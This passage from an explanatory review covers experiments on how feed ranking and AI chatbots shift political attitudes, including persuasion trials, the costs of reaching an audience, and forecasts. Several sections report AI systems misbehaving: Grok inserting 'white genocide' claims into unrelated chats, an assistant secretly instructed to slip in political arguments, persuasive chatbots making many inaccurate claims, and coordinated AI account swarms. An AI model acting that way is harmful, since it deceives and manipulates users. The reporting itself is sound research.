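A post in third place with five signs of hostility moved down 150 places. The extension deleted nothing, so participants could still scroll to the post, but they saw 91% fewer hostile posts than the control group.

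The other experiment inserted hostile posts taken from the feeds of participants with the same politics, so a Democrat presumably saw mostly attacks on Republicans. These were the results, measured in degrees on the 100-degree feeling thermometer:

| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
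| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 (95% CI 0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Warmth towards the other party, while browsing | +3.2 (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) |
| Anger while browsing, on a 100-point scale | −5.1 | +5.1 |

Each result from the final survey is weak on its own because its confidence interval nearly reaches zero. But the two results came from different participants and went in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. If both estimate the same effect, their weighted average is about 2.3 degrees, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 3.8. So the change in hostile posts very probably affected people's feelings, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

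The average participant saw 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile. A 91% cut therefore removed about 15 hostile posts a day, while a 23% increase added only about four. (The extension inserted about 11 a day, but some were probably further down than people scrolled.) Yet the two changes had effects of similar size, so it may take fewer posts to raise hostility than to reduce it, perhaps because the inserted posts came from the 100 most hostile ones available. The intervals are wide enough that chance could also explain the result.

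Participants knew that the extension would alter their feeds, but not whether they would see more or less hostility, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. Afterwards, 74% said they had noticed no effect on their experience, and the others guessed changes that the researchers had not made. This makes it less likely that participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

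Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of the effects to about three years of growth in American affective polarization. The changes in anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey, the day after the experiment ended. The change in warmth was still there, but Beckwith points out in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* that nobody knows whether it lasted beyond that.

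### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray and colleagues tested whether such effects last longer and occur on other platforms. They held a competition for ranking algorithms that might improve political life, then tested three winning entries and two algorithms of their own. The sample was 9,386 Americans who kept a browser extension installed for at least a week. The extension altered their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds between September 2024 and February 2025. The control group's posts passed through the same server with the same half-second delay, so slower loading could not explain any difference between the groups.

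| Ranking | What it did | Change in affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 SD |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042 SD* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with surprising ones, such as news that Texas produces more solar energy than California | −0.020 SD |
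| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected supporters of both parties to value | −0.011 SD |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 SD* |
| **All five pooled** | | **−0.027 SD*** |

An asterisk marks results that were statistically significant at the 5% level.

The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.051 to −0.003 SD for the pooled effect. The researchers registered this comparison in advance, which makes the result more credible. But it was one of about ten main outcomes, and its p-value of roughly 0.02 would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for testing that many. All five rankings moved polarization in the same direction, which is encouraging, but they shared a control group. If that group became slightly more polarized by chance, all five rankings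 would look effective.

The index combines thermometer ratings with questions about how comfortable people are having friends from each party. On the thermometer alone, people rated their own party an average of about 40 degrees above the other one, and the rankings narrowed that gap by 1.5 degrees. The change falls just short of statistical significance, with an interval from a narrowing of 3.0 degrees to a widening of 0.1.

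Stray and colleagues describe the 1.5 degrees as similar to the 2.1 in the earlier experiment on X. But the 2.1 measures only warming towards the other party, while the 1.5 also includes cooling towards people's own party. These two changes contributed about equally to the index. If the same is true of the thermometer, people warmed to the other party by only about 0.7 degrees, a third of the effect in the earlier experiment.

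The pooled effect is also about as small as some of the Facebook estimates that Nyhan and colleagues reported as null results, which were mostly between −0.03 and 0.03 SD. The two sets of experiments therefore disagree less than their headlines suggest.

Most other outcomes didn't change significantly, including well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence, and beliefs about whether the other party supports violence. The interval for support for violence runs from about −0.02 to 0.06 SD. The interval for news knowledge is wider, from −0.11 to 0.07 SD. General trust in other people did rise, by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

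Users rated their experience of the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 SD. The decline came mainly from people assigned to Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which replaced or diluted what they would otherwise have seen with posts from accounts they didn't follow.

### The cost in time

A company would find it expensive to steer its feed if users left as a result. Stray and colleagues found small changes in daily use:

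| Platform | Average daily use on a computer | Pooled change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 5.6 minutes | −0.37 minutes | −7% |
| Reddit | 1.8 minutes | −0.20 minutes | −11% |
| X | 3.0 minutes | +0.32 minutes | +11% |

These pooled figures need some caution because they are almost identical to the paper's estimates for the two "bridging" rankings alone, which suggests that the other three barely contributed. A simple average of the five rankings gives −0.29 minutes for Facebook, −0.12 for Reddit and +0.13 for X. The increase on X also depended on the ranking, since Diverse Approval cut time there by half a minute a day.

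Other experiments suggest that showing people less toxic or hostile content modestly reduces engagement. ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) describes an experiment in which an extension hid toxic posts and people spent about 9% less time on Facebook. The platforms' algorithms kept selecting as much toxic content for these users as for the control group. The early version of the paper on the X experiment found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, but The Decoder's account of the published version reports that people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes.

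A company that wanted to steer attitudes could probably tolerate losses of this size. Competition for users would be a weak safeguard, especially if most users didn't notice the change.

### What might change on a whole platform

The effect on polarization could be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed. The extension worked only on computers, where the average participant used the three platforms for about 8.5 minutes a day. Half the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, so the extension probably left most of what they saw unchanged.

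Stray and colleagues recruited people who said that at least 30% of their social media use was on a computer. If that share was exactly 30% for everyone, and effects grow in proportion to exposure, extending the rankings to phones would narrow the gap between the parties by about 5 degrees:

1.5 ÷ 0.30 = 5

This is an illustration, not a forecast. Many participants must have used computers for more than 30% of their browsing, which would make the figure smaller. The experiment on X also gives little reason to assume proportional effects, since adding four posts a day had about as much effect as removing 15.

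Like Meta's experiments, this one could not measure how the people who write posts would respond to a change in everyone's feed. Stray and colleagues expect that response to strengthen the effect. It could instead weaken the effect if publishers learned to write equally divisive posts in the polite tone that the classifiers reward.

The sample is another reason to expect a smaller effect, because these volunteers may respond more strongly than other users would. More than 250,000 people began the screening survey, and fewer than 4% ended up in the sample. About 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

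Many also stopped answering surveys. Of the 16,823 people who completed the first survey, 5,700 answered the pre-election survey and 3,739 answered the January survey. Within the final sample, 53% answered at least one of the later surveys. Response rates were similar in the treatment and control groups, so dropout probably did not create the effect. But the effect was measured among people who stayed, and they may have been more receptive to the changes than those who left.

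It is also unclear how much the result depends on X. Among people who had not used X in the two weeks before the changes began, the effect was −0.015 SD and not significant. When the researchers excluded only people who had used X for more than five minutes a week, the effect remained at −0.027 SD.

When the final survey measured polarization, participants had used the changed feeds for only about three to four months rather than the full six, because technical delays meant that some rankings began in September and others in October. Stray and colleagues think this was long enough for people to adjust, and that the effect would last as long as the ranking did.

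### An operator with other aims

The same tools can make people more hostile. When Piccardi and colleagues showed participants more hostile posts on X, participants' feelings towards the other party cooled by 2.5 degrees within a week. Unlike the researchers, a platform's owner would have access to every post, control of the phone app and years to experiment, and would not need to ask for consent. The owner could also learn which posts most affect which users.

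An experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, gives a better idea of what full control of the ranking can do. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how William Brady and colleagues assigned 2,000 users to different feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, as X and Meta do. Compared with a chronological feed, it showed users about 37% more moral outrage and political content before the election and nearly 80% more afterwards.

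Users of this feed came to see the people in their network as more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. Despite the large change in what they saw, their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. However, Bluesky's users lean left, and effects on behaviour might take longer than two months to appear.

There is therefore some evidence that an operator could divide the public by re-ranking feeds, though the measured effects are small and might fade once the feed returned to normal. The evidence that an operator could win people over to the other side is much weaker. The hostile posts that researchers added on X came from the feeds of people who shared the participants' politics, so they mostly reinforced feelings participants already had. Persuading Republicans to support a Democratic policy requires them to accept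 an unwelcome message, which neither extension experiment directly tried to achieve.

### Party feelings and specific beliefs

Hostile posts express almost exactly the feeling that the thermometer measures. Someone can read several attacks on Republicans and then rate Republicans more coldly without accepting any particular claim about them. Convincing the same person that crime is rising or that an election was rigged is harder, because they must believe that claim over whatever they have heard elsewhere.

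Add News was the ranking designed to improve what people knew. It reduced affective polarization, but participants did no better on a quiz in which they judged whether recent political headlines were true. The interval for the effect on quiz scores excludes an improvement of more than about 0.04 SD. The quiz covered only five headlines at a time, so it could have missed knowledge of other stories.

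Beliefs can also change without a change in feelings about the parties. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, X's own ranking shifted opinions on policy and current events but did not detectably change affective polarization. A feed's effect on feeling-thermometer ratings, or the lack of one, is therefore a poor guide to whether the feed could spread a particular belief.

Controlling the order of posts helps an operator mainly with the first step in Zaller's model, getting people to receive a message. In the Reddit experiment, people were more likely to choose a post when it was placed higher, but no more likely to trust it. An operator could put a false claim at the top of every feed until nearly all users had seen it, but none of these experiments measured how many would believe it.

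## Chatbots: persuasive in experiments, but short of an audience

Ranking mainly helps a message get seen, whereas most chatbot experiments measure whether people accept it. In these experiments, researchers pay people to talk with a language model instructed to change their minds. Chatbots are very persuasive under these conditions.

### How far a conversation moves opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of trials, in which 19 language models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model for about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. In the average version of the experiment, agreement ended 9.4 points higher than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Many small shifts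 could produce that average, so it doesn't mean that 9.4% of people changed sides.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had AI models argue for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. More than 2,000 people took part in the American experiment, according to Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. Talking for about six minutes with a model that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. That is well below the average effect on policy questions, probably because voters already knew a lot about the candidates, but more than video advertisements usually achieve. Nature Asia pointed out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign could be different.

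Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, measured how many people changed sides. Across two experiments with 19,145 people, chatbots argued about a $15 minimum wage and about whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. In the second experiment, each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view:

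| Model | Increase in people taking the chatbot's side |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 percentage points |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 |

These averages are imprecise because the effects varied with the topic and the side the chatbot took. But the chatbots ranked in the same order on both topics, and on the minimum wage Claude's lead over Grok (16.7 points versus 10.7) is unlikely to be due to chance.

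The first experiment also compared chatbots with a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. On college fees, the chatbots raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points and the video raised it by 13.5. The researchers concluded that recent gains in general capability had made models substantially more persuasive, but earlier results cast doubt on that explanation. In March 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison with an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On college fees, the chatbot's effect was also 20.3 points, while a campaign video's was 19.1. On the minimum wage, the chatbot's effect was 12.5 points in March and 13.6 with the newer models. The chatbots' advantage therefore grew mainly because the video did worse in the later experiment, perhaps because the participants were different.

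### What makes a chatbot more persuasive, and less accurate

Bigger models were more persuasive in the 2025 British trials, but ten times as much training computation added only about 1.6 points. How developers trained a model after its initial learning mattered more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade the person most, and the chatbot sent that one. This made open models, which anyone can download, 2.3 points more persuasive. One small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The researchers concluded that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive chatbots. However, the small model relied on a version of GPT-4o to choose its replies.

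Tailoring arguments to the individual added only 0.4 points, which gives little support to the fear that AI will persuade mainly by exploiting what it knows about each voter. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It also found no clear advantage for interactive messages, whereas in the British trials a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message from the same model. The British result probably deserves more weight because the trials were so large.

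The most effective instruction in those trials was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, which produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the amount of information explains why chatbots persuade so well. It compared models with human experts in text conversations with 6,923 people. On the 100-point scale, the models beat elite debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9, although the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours.

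The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had spent another eight hours training against the AI. The limited models made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. This fits the theory that a large number of claims is what persuades people, but the limits changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

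The benchmark by Chen and colleagues is another reason for caution, because telling models to use information produced no overall gain there. The best instruction apparently depends on the model, since this one raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0.

Chatbots that made more claims also tended to be less accurate. In the 2025 British trials, an automated check, whose ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the newer version of GPT-4o, it rated 62% of claims as accurate when the model was instructed to use information and 78% when it had other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points. These conversations contained about 22 claims, of which 30%, or six or seven,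 were inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in the average conversation.

The errors probably weren't what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. But people were bad at noticing errors. In the contests with human experts, the share of claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to people's sense that their partner had lied. Vargiu and Nai (2025) also note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that chatbots are less accurate when they support right-wing positions.

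### What remains months later

The effects fade, although some of the change can last for months:

| Study | Immediate effect | Time until follow-up | Effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, GPT-4o | Varied by conversation | One month | 36% to 42% of the original |
| Lin and colleagues | Varied by election | More than a month | About a third of the original |
| Chen and colleagues, question on college fees | 15.5 percentage points | Five weeks | 6.9 percentage points |
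| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 12.9 points on a 100-point scale | Five to ten months | 1.9 points |

The human persuaders in the last study, who included experts and members of the public, did worse. Their average effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. A single conversation in January, with a chatbot or a person, would probably have little influence on a vote in November. Repeated conversations might do more, but these experiments didn't test that.

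Fading matters less if a chatbot can get people to act immediately. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

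Different approaches worked best for changing opinions and for getting signatures. Giving people information worked well for changing opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already did. A chatbot might therefore help a campaign more by getting its supporters to act than by converting its opponents. But signing a petition takes only a minute, and the experiments did not test whether people would vote.

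### What it costs to find an audience

Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge in each of their papers that it may be hard to get people to hold such conversations without paying them. In a 2025 study, Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the cost of finding an audience.

They first measured acceptance. In an experiment with 5,198 people, a chatbot argued for lower college fees for illegal immigrants, and a teacher made the same case in a three-minute video. The two were equally persuasive, both immediately and five weeks later. In a second experiment, with 5,267 people, a chatbot and real campaign videos were about equally persuasive across three issues, at least as measured by how many people supported each policy. For their cost estimates, Chen and colleagues assumed either method would have a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, roughly the average across the three questions in their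 five-week survey.

In February 2025 they spent $199.74 on advertisements inviting people on Meta's platforms to talk with a chatbot. The advertisements reached 14,523 accounts and led to 650 clicks, but only 55 people wrote anything to the chatbot. Running the model added about $0.05 per conversation:

($199.74 ÷ 55) + $0.05 = $3.68 per conversation

$3.68 ÷ 0.05 = **$74 per person persuaded**

The comparison was with video advertisements that YouTube viewers can't skip. Political practitioners told the researchers that these cost about $50 per 1,000 views in the 2024 campaign, or $0.05 each. The researchers assumed that a video on YouTube would have only 1% of its effect in the experiment, because people there aren't paid to pay attention. This reduced the effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05:

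$0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = **$100 per person persuaded**

The chatbot's cost per person persuaded fell to $53 when people were recruited with a $1 gift card, and to $48 when they were recruited through Prolific. The paper therefore reports a range of $48 to $74 for chatbots, compared with $100 for advertisements. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, gives almost the same range for the version later published in a journal.

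### Why chatbots look cheaper

The chatbot's apparent advantage depends on treating the two methods differently. Chen and colleagues had asked 12 experts how much of a video's measured effect would survive in a real YouTube campaign. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used the lowest answer for the advertisement but assumed that the chatbot would keep its whole effect. They acknowledged both choices. Changing them changes the result:

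| Effect the advertisement keeps | Effect the chatbot keeps | Cost per person persuaded by advertisement | Cost per person persuaded by chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | $100 | $74 |
| 14% | 100% | $7 | $74 |
| 14% | 14% | $7 | $526 |
| 60% | 60% | $1.67 | $123 |
| 1% | 1% | $100 | $7,360 |

The chatbot is cheaper only in the first row. A conversation recruited through Meta costs about 74 times as much as a video view, so it has to be at least 74 times as effective to be better value. Even if the chatbot keeps its whole effect, it is better value only if the advertisement keeps less than about 1.4% of its own. Newer models do little to change this, because chatbots were only 1.5 times as persuasive as the video on college fees even in the more favourable benchmark.

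The experts were asked about a video's effect after one day, so applying their 14% to a chatbot conversation is a guess. A smaller discount might be fair, since anyone who replies to a chatbot is paying some attention, whereas a YouTube viewer may look away until the video they want begins. But the $74 estimate counts people who wrote a single message, while the median participant in the experiments wrote four. Chen and colleagues also found that people who came from Meta engaged less with the chatbot than those on Prolific.

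The advertisement may also be cheaper than the researchers assumed. According to Google's figures, the price is $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views. At those prices, even an advertisement that kept 1% of its effect would cost $5 to $16 per person persuaded. Cheaper recruiting methods do not change the conclusion. Through Prolific, a chatbot that kept 14% of its effect would cost about $341 per person persuaded.

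Finding enough people is a further problem. In the campaign that offered $1, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 held a conversation in which they made two or more statements, fewer than one in 100. Even among the people who opened the chat, 59% wrote nothing. Chen and colleagues calculated what would happen if the same advertisement reached 130 million American adults:

130 million × (73 ÷ 8,253) = about 1.1 million conversations

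1.1 million × 0.05 = about 57,000 people persuaded

At the rate the researchers paid, this would cost about $4 million, which a presidential campaign could easily afford. But few people want to talk to a chatbot. For every 1,000 people the invitation reached, the chatbot would persuade 0.4 people even if it kept its whole effect, while a video advertisement that kept 14% of its effect would persuade seven. Even fewer people might respond to an invitation from a real campaign, because this one came from a university, and people tend to respond more readily to universities.

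Prolific can't solve this problem either. It has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so persuading one in 20 of them would produce 5,500 votes.

### An assistant that people already use

A company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to buy an audience. Few people use chatbots for news, but many more use them for work, shopping or homework, and the company could tell the model to slip political arguments into those conversations. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball.

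Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a subtler effort. They built an assistant that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 and could search the web, write code and hold spoken conversations. They recruited users by emailing registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota rather than through a survey panel, but still paid them. Participants used the assistant for four weeks before the main experiment, which gave them time to get used to it.

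During the third of those weeks, the researchers ran a smaller experiment. They paid everyone to discuss social media with the assistant, which they had secretly instructed either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced account. People who got the favourable version became 0.17 SD more positive about social media than those who got the balanced one, and 0.10 SD of that remained three weeks later. The effect is somewhat smaller than the quarter of a standard deviation that slanted AI summaries produced in the mock search experiment on health. In both cases, however, the researchers had chosen the topic and made sure that people encountered it.

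The main experiment removed that guarantee. Velez and colleagues randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks:

- In the stealth group, the assistant argued against the user's existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It could bring up the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the conversation was already about something related, such as jobs or taxes.
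- The control group used the ordinary assistant.
- The third group also used the ordinary assistant, but at the end had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The researchers chose basic income because most people have no firm opinion on it and it comes up naturally in conversations about money and work. These were the effects:

| | Eight weeks of stealth arguments | One open conversation |
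|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes towards basic income | 0.034 SD (95% CI 0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in the direction argued | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The stealth effect is barely distinguishable from zero, and the weekly surveys gave no sign that it was growing.

Few conversations were suitable for raising basic income, which explains part of the difference. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest for all three groups and suggested economic topics on its home page. Even so, 40% of the stealth group never encountered the subject, and the assistant mentioned it in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

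But the lack of an audience isn't the main explanation. Assignment to the stealth group raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect by that share gives an estimate for the people who heard one:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 = about 0.07 SD

This is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Reaching everyone would therefore have roughly doubled the overall effect, while making each argument as persuasive as an open conversation would have multiplied it by five. In a typical stealth conversation that mentioned basic income, the assistant devoted 54 words to it, compared with 212 in the open one. Hearing more of these short arguments didn't seem to increase the effect. Some people's earlier conversations had suggested that the subject would come up often. These people did hear more than twice as many persuasive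 arguments, but their opinions changed no more than anyone else's.

The comparison also favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, whereas some of the stealth arguments were weeks old. If the open conversation's effect fell to 40% of its initial size after a month, as in some of the earlier trials, it would be about 0.14 SD, still four times the stealth effect. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey to measure how both effects lasted, but cancelled it because the first stealth result was so small.

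Even the open conversation may be less persuasive outside survey panels. In an earlier test on Prolific, similar conversations about basic income moved people by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude, compared with 0.36 SD among the voters in the experiment. The difference is only suggestive because the samples and procedures also differed, but it matters because most other chatbot experiments recruited through Prolific too.

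### Whether users would notice

A company could get a larger effect by telling its assistant to raise politics more often or argue at greater length. Velez and colleagues think users would notice this and switch to competitors. Their evidence that users would notice is reasonably good. People in the stealth group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the assistant was biased (0.12 SD) or trying to persuade them (0.13 SD), even though it rarely mentioned basic income. People rated the open chatbot 1.55 SD higher than a neutral one on trying to persuade them.

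Suspicion of a chatbot can also make its arguments less effective. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased.

The evidence that users would leave is weaker. The stealth group said they were less willing to keep using the assistant or recommend it to a friend, by 0.11 SD each. But they trusted it about as much as other participants and sent about as many messages. Since the researchers paid people who held at least ten conversations a week, their usage doesn't show what they would have done without payment. People who rely on an assistant for their work may also put up with a little bias.

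The experiment's instructions were deliberately mild, and a company could go further. It could train its model specifically to persuade, although the best such method in the British trials added only about two points for open models and less than one for the developers' own models. It could also slant its answers on many topics instead of one. This would create more opportunities to persuade, but it would also give outsiders more chances to detect the slant by asking the assistant the same questions over time.

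An assistant would have the most opportunity to persuade when users raise politics themselves, because it could then argue at length without changing the subject. Such conversations are uncommon. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, just over a month before the midterm elections. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. Users asked for advice on how to vote in about one in 10,000 conversations.

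## What has been forecast about persuasion by more capable AI

The chatbot experiments measured existing systems. People who make forecasts about more capable systems have usually said more about how convincing those systems will be than about how many people will listen to them.

The best-known forecast came from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who posted on October 25, 2023, that he expected AI to achieve "superhuman persuasion" well before it surpassed people in general intelligence. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post, and Lee (2023), in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, reported it as a warning. Altman did not define either term or mention an audience. If he meant changing more minds per conversation than the best human persuaders, AI has already done so in one setting, where models beat elite debaters in text conversations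 with paid participants. He may instead have meant changing more minds in total than a president or a television network can, which would also depend on how many people the AI talks to.

Two years later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman worried that if the whole world talks to one model, which keeps learning from those conversations, the model might "subtly" convince people of something without anyone intending it. He said that 10% of the world used ChatGPT each week and guessed the figure might reach 30% a year later. His interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he finds people hard to persuade.

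The evidence for a large audience is much stronger for Altman's second forecast. But weekly use only measures reach, and most conversations with an assistant have nothing to do with politics. The forecast is also hard to test, because an experiment needs a comparison group that the model has not influenced. If the model slowly shifted everyone's views in the same direction, including those of people who only talk to its users, comparing users with non-users would miss part of the change.

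### Two earlier essays

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* (2020), by Daniel Kokotajlo, lists six kinds of tool, including "feeders" (recommendation feeds and search engines), chatbots with millions of daily users, and "coaches" that advise a human persuader during a conversation. Kokotajlo expected the tools to improve gradually and society's ability to reason to decline modestly. He gave a 5% chance that persuasion tools were a more important problem than AI alignment, which is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

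His argument assumes that people already get their news from feeds. That is roughly right as a statement about reach, though most people still don't call social media their main source. He also thought small improvements could matter a great deal, for example if a tool made a group's messages spread 10% better. Whether they would depends on how well the messages spread already. Suppose each person who sees a message passes it on to *R* others on average. If *R* is below 1, the total audience for each person initially reached is:

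1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *R*)

Raising *R* from 0.5 to 0.55 increases that audience only from 2 people to 2.2, whereas raising it from 0.95 to 1.045 lets the message keep spreading until there are no new people to reach. So a slightly better message could have a very large effect, but only if it was already close to spreading by itself.

Kokotajlo acknowledged that if every ideology had equally good persuasion tools, the balance between them might not change. He thought it more likely that the richest groups would have the best tools.

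Beth Barnes gave the most precise forecasts in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). She estimated the chance that each of three systems would become technically possible, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans:

- **A highly competent persuader (15%).** People know that it may lie to them and talk to it for as long as they want. About half come away trusting it more than their other sources.
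- **A companion (30%).** After some months, about half of its users have an emotional bond with it, and it influences their opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would.
- **An assistant (30%).** About half of its users turn to it for advice before their friends and let it filter their news.

Barnes called these "very made-up numbers", but her essay deals with exposure more directly than the other forecasts. She saw no good evidence that brief messages change people's politics much, and noted that only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. She also thought evolution had probably made people hard for strangers to manipulate. In her view, the main limit on persuasion is the supply of personal attention. A spouse has years to persuade someone, compared with a canvasser's few minutes, so an AI no more persuasive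 than a spouse could have a large effect if enough people lived with such an AI.

People do now spend time with such systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the research, reports that companion apps have tens of millions of users and ChatGPT has 700 million a week. The part of Barnes's assistant forecast that matters most for politics is further off, since only 1% of people in the Reuters Institute's survey say chatbots are their main source of news. The experiment with a stealth assistant doesn't refute her forecast, because its users heard a sentence or two about basic income now and then, whereas she imagined people who ask the assistant what to think.

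### Coordinated AI accounts

In January 2026, 22 researchers warned in *Science* about swarms of AI-controlled accounts. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) defines a swarm as a set of such accounts that keep lasting identities, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, and adapt to people's responses. Swarms need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. The researchers think the main danger is false consensus. People often judge what is reasonable by what others seem to think, so thousands of apparently independent accounts could change opinions without making a better argument.

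This forecast assumes that platforms will show the accounts' posts to many people. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that the harms are conditional, and say they are more likely where recommendation systems reward coordinated messages and platforms make money from engagement whether or not it is authentic.

Their historical example shows how hard the assumption is to meet. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a network of fake Twitter accounts, and 1% of users saw 70% of its content. The research they cite found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that AI could overcome the cost, slow pace and limited experimentation of human operators. But if a new network's audience were as concentrated as the old one's, posting ten times as much would mostly mean that the same people saw ten times as much. AI would have to find new audiences as well as write more, so the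 claim that swarms could map communities and win followers in them matters more than the claim that they could write cheaply.

Schroeder and colleagues also describe a response that could limit swarms. If AI posts flood a platform, its ranking system and users may rely more on follower counts, verification and existing fame. That would make it harder for new fake accounts to reach anyone, but also harder for ordinary people to be heard.

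Two of the harms they describe don't require a mass audience. Thousands of accounts could harass a journalist into silence even if nobody else saw the posts. Operators could also publish false articles for AI developers to collect as training data. The researchers suspect that the pro-Russian "Pravda" network already does this, because it copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. Any effect on the public would then come through chatbots and search summaries that repeat the claims.

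*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) reports no clear evidence, as of October 2026, that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale, although the technology they need was improving quickly and becoming easier to get. This lack of evidence is less reassuring than it would be for a more visible threat, because a successful swarm would look like a crowd of real people.

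### Why more misleading content might change little

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made the best-known sceptical argument in 2023. They argued that the internet already contains far more misinformation than anyone reads, and that most people see little of it because they don't want it and have limited time. Most of it is consumed by a small group with strong prior views, who already have plenty, so making more with AI would do little to increase how much people see. They also doubted that higher quality or personalization would make much difference, partly because a tailored message still has to reach the right person.

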